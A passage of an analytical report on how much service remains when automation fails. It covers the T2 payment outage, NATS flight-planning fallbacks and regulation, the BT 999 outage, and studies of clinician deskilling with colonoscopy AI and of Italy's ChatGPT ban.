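The number of postponements measures lost service but not how many patients were harmed. In June 2025, King's College Hospital confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption, and said that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors. Patient safety can therefore depend on a laboratory maintaining a minimum level of service, even while the hospital's emergency department stays open.

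### Payments: a short list and a long queue

Banks in the euro area pay one another through T2, using their accounts at central banks. T2 belongs to the Eurosystem, made up of the European Central Bank (ECB) and the national central banks of euro-area countries. The ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025* reports that T2 handles an average of 431,067 euro payments a day, worth €1,932.8bn. A related system, T2S, settles trades in securities such as shares and bonds.

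The Eurosystem runs T2 from two regions and aims to resume work in the second within two hours if the first fails, as the ECB's *Business continuity management* explains. If that isn't enough, it has a separate system, ECONS II, which handles only critical payments, and banks type these in themselves. The ECB's *The enhanced contingency solution* (2019) says that central banks can control the flow of payments and decide which go first, and that the system can run for several days in a row. The most important banks must connect to it.

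ECONS II has no record of how much money each bank had in T2 when T2 failed, so its accounts start at zero. Someone has to put money into a bank's account before the bank can pay anyone, as the Dutch central bank (DNB) explains in *ECONS II* (2024). Starting at zero also prevents a bank from spending the same balance in both systems.

The Eurosystem ranks payments by how far the damage would spread if they were late. The most important include margin calls, which are demands for extra security against possible losses on a trade, and payments to CLS, which settles currency trades between banks. If the euro half of a currency trade is missing, the failure can spread to other currencies. A pension payment ranks below a bank's payment to CLS, even though the bank could bear a delay more easily than the pensioner, because a default on the CLS payment could affect many more people.

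On 27 February 2025, a storage component failed, and so did the mechanism that should have taken over. T2S stopped working properly at 08:07 and T2 at 10:15, according to ESMA, the EU's securities regulator. Staff suspected an error in the shared database. If they had been right, switching to the second region would have copied the error there, much as NATS's backup processor received the same faulty flight plan as the main one. They therefore spent hours searching transactions for the mistake.

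The central banks opened ECONS II at 11:30. Reuters' *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025), based on interviews with people familiar with the events, found that only "a few dozen" payments went through it. The rest had to wait. Staff identified the faulty hardware in the afternoon and began moving to the second region shortly before 16:00. Settlement resumed at 18:00.

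(The ECB's annual report says that T2 was down for about 10 hours and T2S for 8. It appears to have swapped them. Debeaumont (2026), in *Market consultation on the effectiveness of cut-off delays*, a set of ECB slides, gives 8 hours for T2 and 10 for T2S, which fits ESMA's times.)

If "a few dozen" means 50, ECONS II settled about 0.01% of the payments that T2 handles on an average day. By value, the share was probably much larger. Half of all T2 payments in 2025 were for less than €6,770, but the average was €4.5m because a small number were very large. Reuters doesn't give the value of the payments that went through, so the fallback ratio can't be calculated in euros.

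Even so, the list was very short. Banks marked 6.8% of their ordinary payments in 2025 as urgent. If that share applies to all of T2, banks send about 29,000 urgent payments a day, hundreds of times as many as ECONS II settled. A payment marked urgent in normal service is not necessarily critical in a failure, and a bank that had confused the two would have found most of its urgent payments stuck in the queue. Körner (2026) reports in *Operational matters* that the ECB later reminded banks which payments qualify as critical.

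The ECB says that the fallback, ECONS II, supported critical payments, and Reuters reports that the disruption did not spread to other currencies. But the failure exposed a weakness in the design. ECONS II ran on separate technology, but the money banks needed to use it depended partly on T2S, which had failed for the same reason as T2. Banks borrow from central banks against collateral, often securities, and with T2 and T2S both down they had trouble moving it, which delayed some processes.

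The larger problem was the slow move to the second region, which could have carried the full load. The move finished at 17:15, seven hours after T2 stopped, when the target was two hours. Moving earlier would have helped far more people than a faster ECONS II. The delay is more defensible than it seems, because the staff were guarding against a real danger and nobody had yet found the evidence that it didn't apply.

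Unlike blood samples, payment orders do not deteriorate while they wait. T2 can also process much more than its normal load. On its busiest day of 2024, it settled 749,825 payments, about 1.8 times that year's daily average. This spare capacity helped central bank staff clear most of the queue by early the next morning.

Reuters found that more than 15,000 Greeks waiting for welfare payments were still paid late, as were many people in Austria expecting salaries or pensions. The ECB had kept the payment day open until midnight, but commercial banks can't always extend their working day to match, as Debeaumont notes. Luckily, the outage came a day before the last working day of the month, when many more people expected to be paid. Alistair Milne, a finance professor at Loughborough University, told Reuters that if the outage had lasted until then, banks would have had to decide whether to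 credit customers with money that hadn't arrived.

ECONS II had little real use before 2025. An earlier version was unavailable when the payment system failed in October 2020, according to the trade site BTW Media. The ECB reports that central banks opened ECONS II on 30 August 2024, but T2 recovered before anyone needed to settle a payment in it. The ECB's *Regular reporting on operational matters* (2024) concludes that opening the system is simple and that staff can do it as a precaution. PYMNTS's *Europe's Central Bank Suffers 2 Payments Outages in 1 Week* reports that T2 failed twice more in the summer of 2026 after a software update, and that the second outage lasted less than an hour.

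The ECB has since moved towards testing the fallback in normal service. Körner describes a six-hour trial planned for 11 March 2026, with mandatory participation for critical banks and real payments, including some to CLS. Such a trial can reveal whether a bank's staff still know how to log in, but it doesn't test the system under overload. The Eurosystem had already decided who should go first, but BTW Media reports that in May 2026 it was still working out how many hours it would need to settle most critical payments through ECONS II.

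### When the alternatives fail together

The three services lose very different amounts of capacity. The railway figures in the table come from the invented example, while the hospital and payment figures come from the Synnovis attack and the 2025 outage.

| | Metro | Laboratory | Payment system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal service | 30 trains an hour | 10,000 GP tests a day | 431,067 payments a day |
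| Fallback service | 20, or 10 without a second layer | 400 a day | A few dozen during the outage |
| Fallback ratio | 67% or 33% | 4% | About 0.01% |
| Who goes first | Passengers stuck between stations | Emergency and urgent patients | Payments whose delay would spread |
| What the others do | Wait or travel another way | Wait or use another provider | Wait in the queue |

Running at a small fraction of normal capacity is easiest to accept when the remaining work can wait. Delaying a payment by a few hours usually does little harm, so T2 could get through most of a day while processing a tiny fraction of its normal volume. A hospital laboratory running at the same fraction would endanger patients within hours. In a longer outage, payment delays would quickly become more harmful as wages and rents fell due.

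Hospitals depend most on spare capacity at other providers. Suppose a region has five laboratories, each able to do 1,000 tests a day and normally doing 900. If one fails, the other four can take 400 of its 900 tests, so diversion gives a fallback ratio of 44%. If two fail, the remaining three can take only 300 of 1,800 tests, or 17%. If all five use the same software and it fails everywhere, the ratio is zero because there is nowhere to send the samples. The ratio falls even though no laboratory has changed its plan.

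The Synnovis attack was closer to the first case. The company served many organisations, but NHS England says appointment cancellations were confined to south-east London. Other trusts could use the donated organs, and other laboratories could test the GPs' samples. An attack on a supplier to laboratories across the country would have removed much of that help, and every affected hospital would have needed group O blood at the same time.

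A metro also sends some passengers to buses and other lines, but its second detection layer lets it keep carrying many itself. ECONS II needs no other payment provider, but banks must have money or collateral available. A hospital can reduce its dependence on others by keeping some capacity for urgent tests on site, with equipment that doesn't need the main laboratory's computers. Where it still relies on its neighbours, the region has to check the hospitals' plans together. Plans that look sound separately can fail if several hospitals name the same neighbour as their fallback and two need it on the same day.

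## Who decides how much service is enough?

In 2017 the CAA admitted that it had "no formal view" on how much disruption to air traffic was acceptable. NATS's licence required it to meet "any reasonable level of overall demand" but did not specify how far service could fall on a bad day. The independent enquiry into the 2014 failure did not find NATS's plans or response deficient, but it agreed that the regulator needed a clearer standard. The CAA and NATS then wrote one together.

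### A standard taken from the past

The CAA used NATS's performance over the previous ten years as its guide to how much service is enough, rather than starting from how many flights an hour the country needs during a failure. It treated that record as acceptable because it had investigated several incidents in that time without needing to take formal enforcement action. It also compared NATS with other European providers and found the record a reasonable starting point.

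The standard sorts engineering failures by the minutes of delay they cause. For each class, the Civil Aviation Authority's *Decision on modifications to Condition 2 of NATS (En Route) plc licence* (2018) gives a possible target, the past average and the number of failures that would trigger formal intervention:

| Class | Minutes of delay | Possible target | Past average | Formal intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
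| Moderate | 10,000–20,000 | One every 2–3 years | One a year | Four or more in a year |
| Major | 20,000–100,000 | One every 5–10 years | One every 3–5 years | Two or more in a year |
| Very major | Over 100,000 | Less than one every 10 years | One every 10 years | Two or more in three years |

The CAA normally relies on the financial penalties in NATS's price controls to deal with smaller failures. After a single moderate failure, it would probably ask for an explanation at working level. After a major one, it would probably want a written account of the causes and repairs. A very major failure might lead to a full investigation, and a prolonged loss of service always would.

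The December 2014 failure caused about 15,000 minutes of delay, which would count as moderate under the new standard. It led to an independent enquiry and a change to NATS's licence, but a similar failure under that standard would probably lead only to a few questions at working level. Either the reaction in 2014 was excessive, or minutes of delay are a poor measure of what the public cares about.

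A single failure in three years, however severe, would also leave NATS within all the thresholds. The CAA can still investigate, as it did after August 2023, but the thresholds alone would not have required it to.

Few people outside the industry helped set these levels. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Proposal to modify Condition 2 of NATS (En Route) plc licence* (2018) records three responses to the 2017 consultation, from NATS's licensed subsidiary, British Airways and the Heathrow Airport Consultative Committee. Five parties responded the following year, none of them a passenger group. One, the air traffic controllers' branch of the union Prospect, objected that delay is a lagging indicator, which may do nothing to address undiscovered software faults. A fault of this kind stopped UK flight planning in 2023. The Civil Aviation Authority had replied to Prospect that the thresholds were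 for failures that had already happened, and that a separate plan would cover prevention.

### How the standard follows the automation

A standard based on an automated system's record changes when the system does. Suppose NATS averaged one moderate failure a year over ten years, and the CAA opened a formal investigation in any year with more than three times the average, meaning four or more failures. If new software halved the failure rate and the CAA recalculated the threshold in the same way, it would investigate after two failures in a year. A year with three failures, previously tolerable, would now lead to an investigation, even though staff could still type as many flight plans as before.

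The standard can also get weaker, because each very major failure raises the past average that the CAA calculates. An average of one in ten years rests on a single failure, and the December 2013 failure was large enough to be that one. The August 2023 failure came less than ten years later. If it also passed 100,000 minutes, which seems likely, a ten-year record ending that autumn would contain two very major failures, and the CAA would have calculated an average of one in five years.

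The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) has not recalculated the figures in this way. According to its *Recommendations from the Independent Review* (2025), NATS has since reviewed its approach to resilience and still aims for the performance standards of 2018. For now, then, the minimum service level for the late 2020s is based on how well NATS's computers ran between about 2007 and 2016.

A more basic weakness is that the thresholds limit how often failures happen and how much delay they cause, but set no minimum for the service that must remain. An operator whose automated system never failed could meet the standard with no manual capacity. NATS could have removed six of its seven typing terminals without moving closer to a threshold until the next failure, and such a cut could go unnoticed for longer as the automation improves.

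### What the resilience plan added

The 2018 licence change required NATS to write a resilience plan, review it at least every two years and have its board certify that the plan was fit for purpose. The CAA may appoint an independent reviewer and publishes the reviewer's conclusions. The CAA's guidance calls for fallback and recovery plans, rules for triggering each level of command, priorities for scarce capacity and regular exercises, but not for an estimate of how many flights NATS could handle in each fallback mode.

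NATS submitted a plan in March 2019. The consultancy Steer reviewed it for the CAA and judged it fit for purpose. Steer's task did not include assessing the resilience of individual computer systems, so its approval covered NATS's procedures but not the adequacy of any particular fallback.

Steer's *Assessment of NERL's Resilience Plan* (2020) explains how NATS used the CAA's thresholds. For each major asset and group of staff, NATS asked whether a failure could cause enough disruption to trigger formal intervention. If so, NATS could make the failure less likely, find a way to recover faster, or accept the risk. It could accept a risk if the failure was unlikely enough, or if the remedy would cost too much compared with the disruption.

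NATS's experts also estimated how long each asset could be out of action before the effects became unacceptable, and whether they could restore it in time. They tended to be more confident about preventing failures than about recovering from them. Steer found this understandable, because the systems were very reliable but their loss would quickly cause severe disruption. Steer also suggested that NATS study partial failures, since the usual method covers only the complete loss of an asset.

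In practice, NATS chose its own fallback capacity, within limits based on its own record. Airlines had some influence through the price controls. Before the 2015–2019 period, the industry told the CAA that it was content with NATS's performance and unwilling to pay more to improve it. Passengers had much less influence. The CAA panel found that consumers have little input into NATS's investment plans compared with water and energy, where customer groups challenge companies' plans. Yet research NATS commissioned in 2021 found that passengers rank resilience highly.

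### Would more typists have been worth the money?

Whether NATS's roster of 200 extra typists, at £10.75m a year, would have paid for itself depends on how much of a loss like August 2023's it would avert. If *L* is the loss from one failure, *s* the share that the roster averts and *C* its yearly cost, then:

break-even interval = *sL* / *C*

| Share of loss averted | Years between failures at break-even, £75m loss | Years between failures at break-even, £100m loss |
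|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 7.0 | 9.3 |
| 75% | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| 25% | 1.7 | 2.3 |

The six-hour outage, which leaves a backlog of 4,140 plans when staff type 60 an hour, gives a rough estimate of the share. If "80%" means 80% of the typical 750 plans an hour, the larger team would type 600 an hour and leave 900, which is 78% fewer. If it means 80% of the peak rate of 900, the team would type 720 an hour and leave 180, which is 96% fewer. But the loss may not fall in proportion to the backlog, and NATS expects more errors and more changes to plans during a failure. The 75% row is therefore plausible only if 200 people could type accurately at that speed, which nobody has demonstrated.

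The CAA's table gives a past average of one very major failure in ten years. At that rate, losses from failures as costly as August 2023's would average £7.5m to £10m a year, slightly less than the roster costs. The CAA would tolerate up to one failure in three years without formal intervention. Losses would then average £25m to £33m a year, and the roster would pay for itself if it averted 32% to 43% of them. So the extra staff are a poor investment at the failure rate the CAA considers normal, but probably a good one at the worst rate it would tolerate.

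The CAA's rates overstate how often the roster would help, because they cover every kind of engineering failure and typists help only when flight-plan processing stops. NATS also costed the roster for only the busiest seven months, so a failure in winter would still leave staff typing about 60 plans an hour. On these figures, the panel was probably right to accept that the full roster cost too much.

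A smaller expansion does not look like much better value if cost rises in proportion to capacity. Doubling manual capacity to 120 plans an hour would cost roughly £1m to £1.2m a year, or £10m to £12m over ten years. In the same six-hour example, it would shrink the backlog by 9%, saving about £7m to £9m over the ten years if there is one such failure and the loss falls by the same percentage. But the first additions may cost less than the average. NATS could, for example, train its Prestwick staff to enter complete plans on the terminals they already have.

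The panel also asked what it would cost to keep more experienced engineers on site. On public holidays such as 28 August, NATS's system experts were on call at home. NATS estimated that having them at both centres at all times would require 102 more staff and cost £11.5m to £16.9m a year. It also worried about how the extra staff would maintain their expertise, since its existing experts learn by working on projects.

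This costs more than the typists but might be better value. System experts can help with failures in many systems, and a shorter outage reduces the backlog far more than faster typing does. The panel recommended a cheaper version, with experts on site in the busy summer months. NATS responded by changing its incident command structure and staff roles, and the Civil Aviation Authority accepted these changes as sufficient in 2025.

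### What NATS had to lose

The break-even test includes everybody's losses, but NATS bore only a small part of them. The CAA panel put the airlines' costs at about £65m. NATS expected a penalty of about £1.8m for 2023, and without the August failure it would have paid none. Based on penalties alone, the typists would have been worth hiring only if such a failure happened every two months.

The CAA caps the penalties for delay at 1.25% of NATS's "determined costs", the main part of the revenue that it lets the company collect. The cap equals a return of about 1% on regulated equity. The panel thought it modest compared with the cost of the failure and NATS's finances.

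It contrasted NATS with the companies that own the cables from offshore wind farms. If a cable fails, the wind farm loses all its revenue, so a fairly small company can badly damage another company's business, much as NATS can damage the airlines'. For a long failure, the cable owner can lose up to half of a year's revenue, spread over as many as five years.

NATS argued that heavy liability could discourage it from restricting traffic when necessary for safety. The panel disagreed because the law, the licence and the company's culture all put safety first, but NATS's concern is not easy to dismiss.

 

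In 2018, the Guild of Air Traffic Control Officers warned against any pressure on staff to handle unsafe levels of traffic or to recover too quickly. A regulator could avoid creating this pressure by penalising poor preparation instead of delay on the day. For example, a fine for having too few trained typists would give controllers no reason to accept extra aircraft.

The panel did not recommend full liability for NATS. Network Rail, which runs the railway tracks, compensates train companies for refunds when it is at fault, but the panel thought that an unlimited risk of this kind would be out of proportion to NATS's revenue and would probably raise the charges that airlines and passengers pay.

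The CAA's measure of delay weakens the incentive further because cancelled flights add no minutes to it. Suppose a failure delays 1,500 flights by 80 minutes each, or 120,000 minutes, which counts as a very major failure. If airlines cancel 500 of those flights, the total falls to 80,000 minutes and the failure counts only as major, although far more passengers are stranded. The CAA says it may take cancellations into account when it investigates, but they do not affect the penalty.

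Equipment failures caused just over 5% of NATS's en-route delay between 2011 and 2023, while shortages of controllers and airspace capacity caused most of the delay attributed to the company. A manager trying to reduce total delay would sensibly work on everyday staffing before a fallback that might be needed once in ten years.

The panel recommended that the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) look for ways to count cancellations and knock-on delays, and that it consider stronger incentives. The CAA classes both recommendations as "embedded" in its regulatory work, but has left them to its next review of NATS's prices, with a final decision due in 2028.

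### Asking about capacity before a failure

NATS notifies the CAA when it plans a significant change to its systems, and the CAA decides whether to audit it. In 2023 it audited 38 of 101 changes. It chooses mainly on safety grounds, so the amount of traffic a safe fallback mode can handle does not ordinarily affect the choice. The CAA did not audit the flight-plan processor's upgrades, partly because it expected little effect on safety if the processor failed. The panel noted that the processor's failure in August 2023 supported this judgement, because it led to no reported safety incident.

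In recommendation 13, the panel asks the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) to give enough weight to airspace capacity in fallback modes when it chooses which systems to audit. Someone outside NATS might then ask, before approving a system that normally handles 800 plans an hour, whether 60 an hour in fallback is enough, which the thresholds don't cover. In December 2025 the CAA described this recommendation as also embedded, but it was still struggling to recruit specialists and didn't expect to be able to do the work until early 2026.

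Recommendation 1 was that NATS review its fallback arrangements to keep as much capacity as possible available without flow restrictions, for as long as possible, and to keep any restrictions to a minimum. NATS submitted evidence that included a review of its systems and a new post of Traffic Volume Manager. The CAA asked for more evidence, and the recommendation was one of two out of 34 still open at the end of 2025.

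The Civil Aviation Authority's *Addendum* (2026) closed the recommendation in June 2026, after NATS provided further evidence. The regulator was satisfied that NATS had fully met the recommendation's intent. But the document does not give how many plans staff can now enter or how long they could keep going before restricting flights, so airlines and passengers can't tell from it whether the fallback ratio is still about 8%. The recommendation's wording made this outcome likely, because "as long as possible" does not commit NATS to any particular level.

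### When a regulator finds a backup too small

Two months before the flight-planning failure, the UK's emergency telephone service broke down. BT, the telecoms company that connects 999 calls, had a backup, but it was too small. *BT fined £17.5m for 999 call-handling failures* (2024), published by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, describes what happened.

At 06:24 on 25 June 2023, an error in a server file began to disconnect calls and log staff out. BT tried to switch to its disaster recovery platform, but the instructions were poor and the team did not know the process well. The attempt failed at 07:33, and the partial failure became total. Staff completed the switch at 08:50 and normal service returned at 16:56, so BT relied on the backup for about three quarters of the incident. The backup struggled with demand, and a UK Government review found that it delayed call transfers. In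 all, nearly 14,000 call attempts from 12,392 callers failed.

Ofcom fined BT £17.5m, reduced by 30% from £25m because BT admitted liability and settled. Even with the discount, the fine was almost ten times NATS's penalty. People reporting a fire can't wait for a telephone line the way passengers can wait for a flight. The emergency services confirmed no cases of serious harm, but Ofcom considered the potential harm extremely significant.

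Ofcom's *Investigation into BT following 999 emergency call service outage* (2023) explains that the law requires telecoms companies to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to prepare for anything that compromises the availability of their services. Ofcom found that BT had neither adequate, tested procedures for dealing with a failure nor an appropriate backup system. It fined BT for this poor preparation as well as for the consequences of the outage.

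The law sets no minimum number of calls that a backup must handle, but Ofcom compared the backup's capacity with the demand that BT could reasonably have expected. The CAA instead compared NATS's failures with its earlier ones. The difference matters as automation improves, because a minimum based on demand does not fall when failures become rarer. If BT's main system became ten times as reliable, just as many people would need an ambulance on the day it failed, so the backup would need the same capacity.

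Ofcom's "appropriate and proportionate" standard leaves a company designing a fallback to guess how much capacity the regulator will later consider sufficient. BT received Ofcom's verdict a year after the failure. A regulator could combine the two approaches by agreeing a minimum hourly capacity in advance, based on expected demand, and testing it under load.

The European Union's AI Act also does not set how much service a fallback must provide. Under Article 15, AI systems classed as high-risk, including some that sort emergency calls, must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers may make a system robust through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". These duties now start in December 2027 at the earliest.

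The article sets no service level for backup or fail-safe plans. A backup could be a second copy of the same model, with the same faults, and a fail-safe plan could stop the system altogether. The duty falls mainly on the developer, who doesn't employ the people answering the calls. An emergency service that buys such a system would still have to decide how many calls its staff must be able to sort by hand.

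## How much can people still do when the automation is gone?

NATS's planned manual capacity of 60 flight plans an hour depends on trained staff working at all seven terminals, typing at the expected speed and making few mistakes. If any of these conditions isn't met, actual capacity is lower, and a flow restriction based on the planned figure lets in more aircraft than staff can handle.

Suppose a failure happens on a public holiday, when only five terminals have trained staff. The staff are out of practice, so each plan takes nine minutes instead of seven. One plan in 20 contains a mistake, and someone has to type it again. The staff then produce 5 × (60 ÷ 9) × 0.95, or about 32 correct plans an hour. Each of the three shortfalls is fairly modest, but multiplied together they remove almost half of the planned capacity.

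An operator can find some shortfalls by checking. Comparing terminals with the list of trained staff would have ruled out the shortfalls at Prestwick. The operator can also check that staff can reach the records they need without the main system, and that they have usable instructions, which BT's team lacked when the 999 service failed. Errors under load are harder to find because they appear only when staff are very busy. Loss of practice is even harder to find because it builds up while the automation is working well.

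### Why staff lose practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why operators of industrial plants and other automated processes struggle to take over when the automation fails. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches the system. When almost nothing happens on the screen, the operator's attention fades within about half an hour. Operators also lose the skills they need to take over, because the automation now does the work that kept those skills fresh.

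Operators have to take over when the automatic controls can no longer handle the process. The process is probably behaving strangely by then, so they need more skill than usual. Knowing the procedure isn't enough without practice, because people recall knowledge more quickly if they use it often, and they learn whether a method works by trying it and seeing the result.

Bainbridge also pointed out that early automated systems relied on operators who had learned to do the job by hand, and that later operators would not have. Manual capacity could therefore hold up for years after automation and then fall as the older staff retire. At NATS, someone who processed flight plans by hand at 25 in 1998 would have been 50 in 2023.

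Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, since they get the least practice from real failures. Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in each shift. Where that is impossible, she suggested simulator practice, although this can only cover faults that someone has thought of.

Her argument is persuasive, but it doesn't predict how much of a skill people lose or how quickly. Recent studies of doctors who use AI have tried to measure this.

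### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen, and the doctor decides what to do about them. If the tool fails, the doctor can still examine just as many patients, so any loss of manual capacity would show up as missed adenomas.

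*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. Because the centres were in a trial, the tool switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction so that doctors had time to get used to the tool. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

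In examinations without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. However, the doctors found about six advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per 100 examinations in both periods.

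Most of the fall came from the five women among the 19 doctors, whose detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be due to chance. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, and the women account for 26 of those. Rates fell the most at the centres where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually high result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

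The doctors' workload changed too. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. In the second period they performed 1,382 examinations, including those with AI, which was 74% more than in the first. These patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways the researchers didn't record, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could strongly affect how many adenomas they find.

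The results with AI make the study harder to interpret. On AI days in the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI before. If the only change had been a loss of unaided skill, detection with AI should have been at least as good as before. Two explanations fit the figures. A change in patients or workload could have lowered both rates, or, as Budzyń and colleagues suggest, trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because the doctors working without it have become worse.

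The study is also a weak test of Bainbridge's argument. The doctors still performed 47% of their examinations without AI in the second period, and three months is a short time to forget a skill built over decades. If the fall is real, reliance on the tool seems a better explanation than lack of practice. In an experiment cited in the letters about the study, doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they used AI, which supports this explanation.

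In one of those letters, also called *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe the change as "skill reallocation". Doctors who trust a tool to spot growths may pay more attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. Patients might be no worse off while the tool works, but if it fails, the doctor needs the neglected skill. The researchers recognise this problem and ask hospitals to preserve the abilities needed without AI.

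In their published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe the study as hypothesis-generating and call for better trials to test whether the effect is real. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

### Later studies found no lasting loss

To test what happens when doctors stop using AI, a Norwegian trial followed 13 of them through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The researchers counted examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that doesn't need a laboratory result.

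| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

(The Polish figures are for adenomas and the Norwegian ones for polyps, so only changes within a row are comparable. In Poland, the last two columns cover alternating days in the same three months.)

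The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI. After losing it, they performed about as well as they had at the start, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. But by then they had gained months of experience, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of the seven doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

The experienced doctors' performance did not measurably improve with AI or decline after it was removed. However, the confidence interval for this group includes a fall of about five percentage points, not much smaller than the fall seen in Poland. By the usual formula, a trial needs about 1,376 examinations in each phase to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 30% to 35%. The Norwegian trial reached that number only with both groups combined.

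Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. The Polish study resembles the first day of a failure, when staff have been relying on the tool until the day before. The Norwegian study resembles a long outage, and its average over the whole phase could hide a bad first week. Both results could be right, because a hospital's detection rate might fall when the tool fails and recover as doctors readjust.

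A study at a Japanese hospital found no decline over a longer period. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,712 patients over three years, half of them in rooms with AI and half in rooms without. In the rooms without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve, while those who started with low rates stayed about the same. Ordinary learning over three years could have offset a loss of skill, so the study shows only that detection did not decline overall.

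*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, points out that doctors working without AI found more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers, and suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. But the researchers matched patients statistically instead of assigning them at random, so the rooms without AI may have received more patients with cancer. Either way, a hospital should track serious findings separately, because the total detection rate can hold steady while doctors miss more of the serious growths.

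All the doctors in these three studies had worked without AI before they used it, so the studies don't test Bainbridge's more worrying prediction, about people who never learn the manual skill. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, in which AI raised detection regardless of the doctor's skill. A trainee's detection rate with AI would therefore overstate what the trainee could do without it.

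### When Italy blocked ChatGPT

Colonoscopy tools help with one part of a task, while ChatGPT can do much more of a software developer's work. In 2023, every developer in Italy lost normal access to ChatGPT at once when the country's data protection authority blocked it over privacy concerns. The block began on 1 April, about four months after ChatGPT's launch, and was lifted in late April.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied Italy's ChatGPT ban by comparing the public activity of Italian developers with that of developers in Austria and France on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Among Italian developers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a new version of a program fell by about half for two business days after the ban and then recovered. Such releases happened on only about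 2.4% of days, and the broader measures of output showed no clear change.

The revised paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), covers more than 36,000 developers and reaches a different conclusion. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two business days of the ban, and the quality of their work rose. Experienced developers saw no overall change, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing beginners down.

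That paper covers only four working days of the ban. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal over all four weeks. Losing ChatGPT cut productivity by 6.4%, measured by new projects, saved changes to code and requests to merge those changes. Beginners had benefited most from access to it, which contradicts the revised paper. The longer period may explain part of the difference, since a beginner can spend a few days on work already under way before getting stuck. The two teams also measured output differently.

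A fall of 6.4% implies a fallback ratio of about 94%, but this is an average over all developers, including those who never used ChatGPT. If a quarter of them used it and only their output changed, those users lost about 26% of their output.

Even that wouldn't be their manual capacity, because developers could still use other AI tools. GitHub Copilot, which completes code as the user types, and the chatbots Claude and Bard kept working throughout the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found that Italians increased their use of tools for bypassing the block. Bonabi and colleagues argue that switching tools and bypassing the block had little effect on their results. Still, a fall in total output doesn't measure how much work people did unaided.

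A useful study of an outage would record whether each user worked unaided, switched to another model or waited, because the drop in total output doesn't show how much people can do without automation. Suppose the total output of 100 developers falls by 10% when one model fails. They might all be working by hand, each losing 10%. Or 80 might have switched to an equally good model and lost nothing, while the other 20 work by hand and lose half their output. If every model failed at once, total output would still fall by 10% in the first case, but by about 50% in the second.

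Italy's ban on ChatGPT also came too early to test how much skill people lose when they stop practicing. Kreitmeir and Raschky quote an Italian developer who called it an essential part of the daily routine, but the developers had all worked without ChatGPT the previous autumn. People who have delegated whole tasks to a model for years could lose far more.

### How to measure actual manual capacity

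The most direct way to measure fallback capacity is to switch the automation off and count what people complete. The Norwegian trial did this. After the tool was removed, the less experienced doctors' detection rate fell to 92% of their rate with it, while the experienced doctors' rate was essentially unchanged. A hospital could use these results to identify which staff would be most affected if the tool failed.

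A hospital can also keep measuring how well staff perform without the tool by switching it off on randomly chosen days, much as the Polish centres did. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice without AI and separate audits of performance with and without it. Comparing days with and without the tool in the same month avoids the main weakness of the Polish before-and-after comparison, because changes in patients and workload affect both kinds of day. On this measure, detection in Poland without AI was 89% of detection with it, although a gap that size could be chance. If the tool helps, patients examined on days without it receive worse care, so the hospital should keep the number of these patients as low as a reliable measurement allows.

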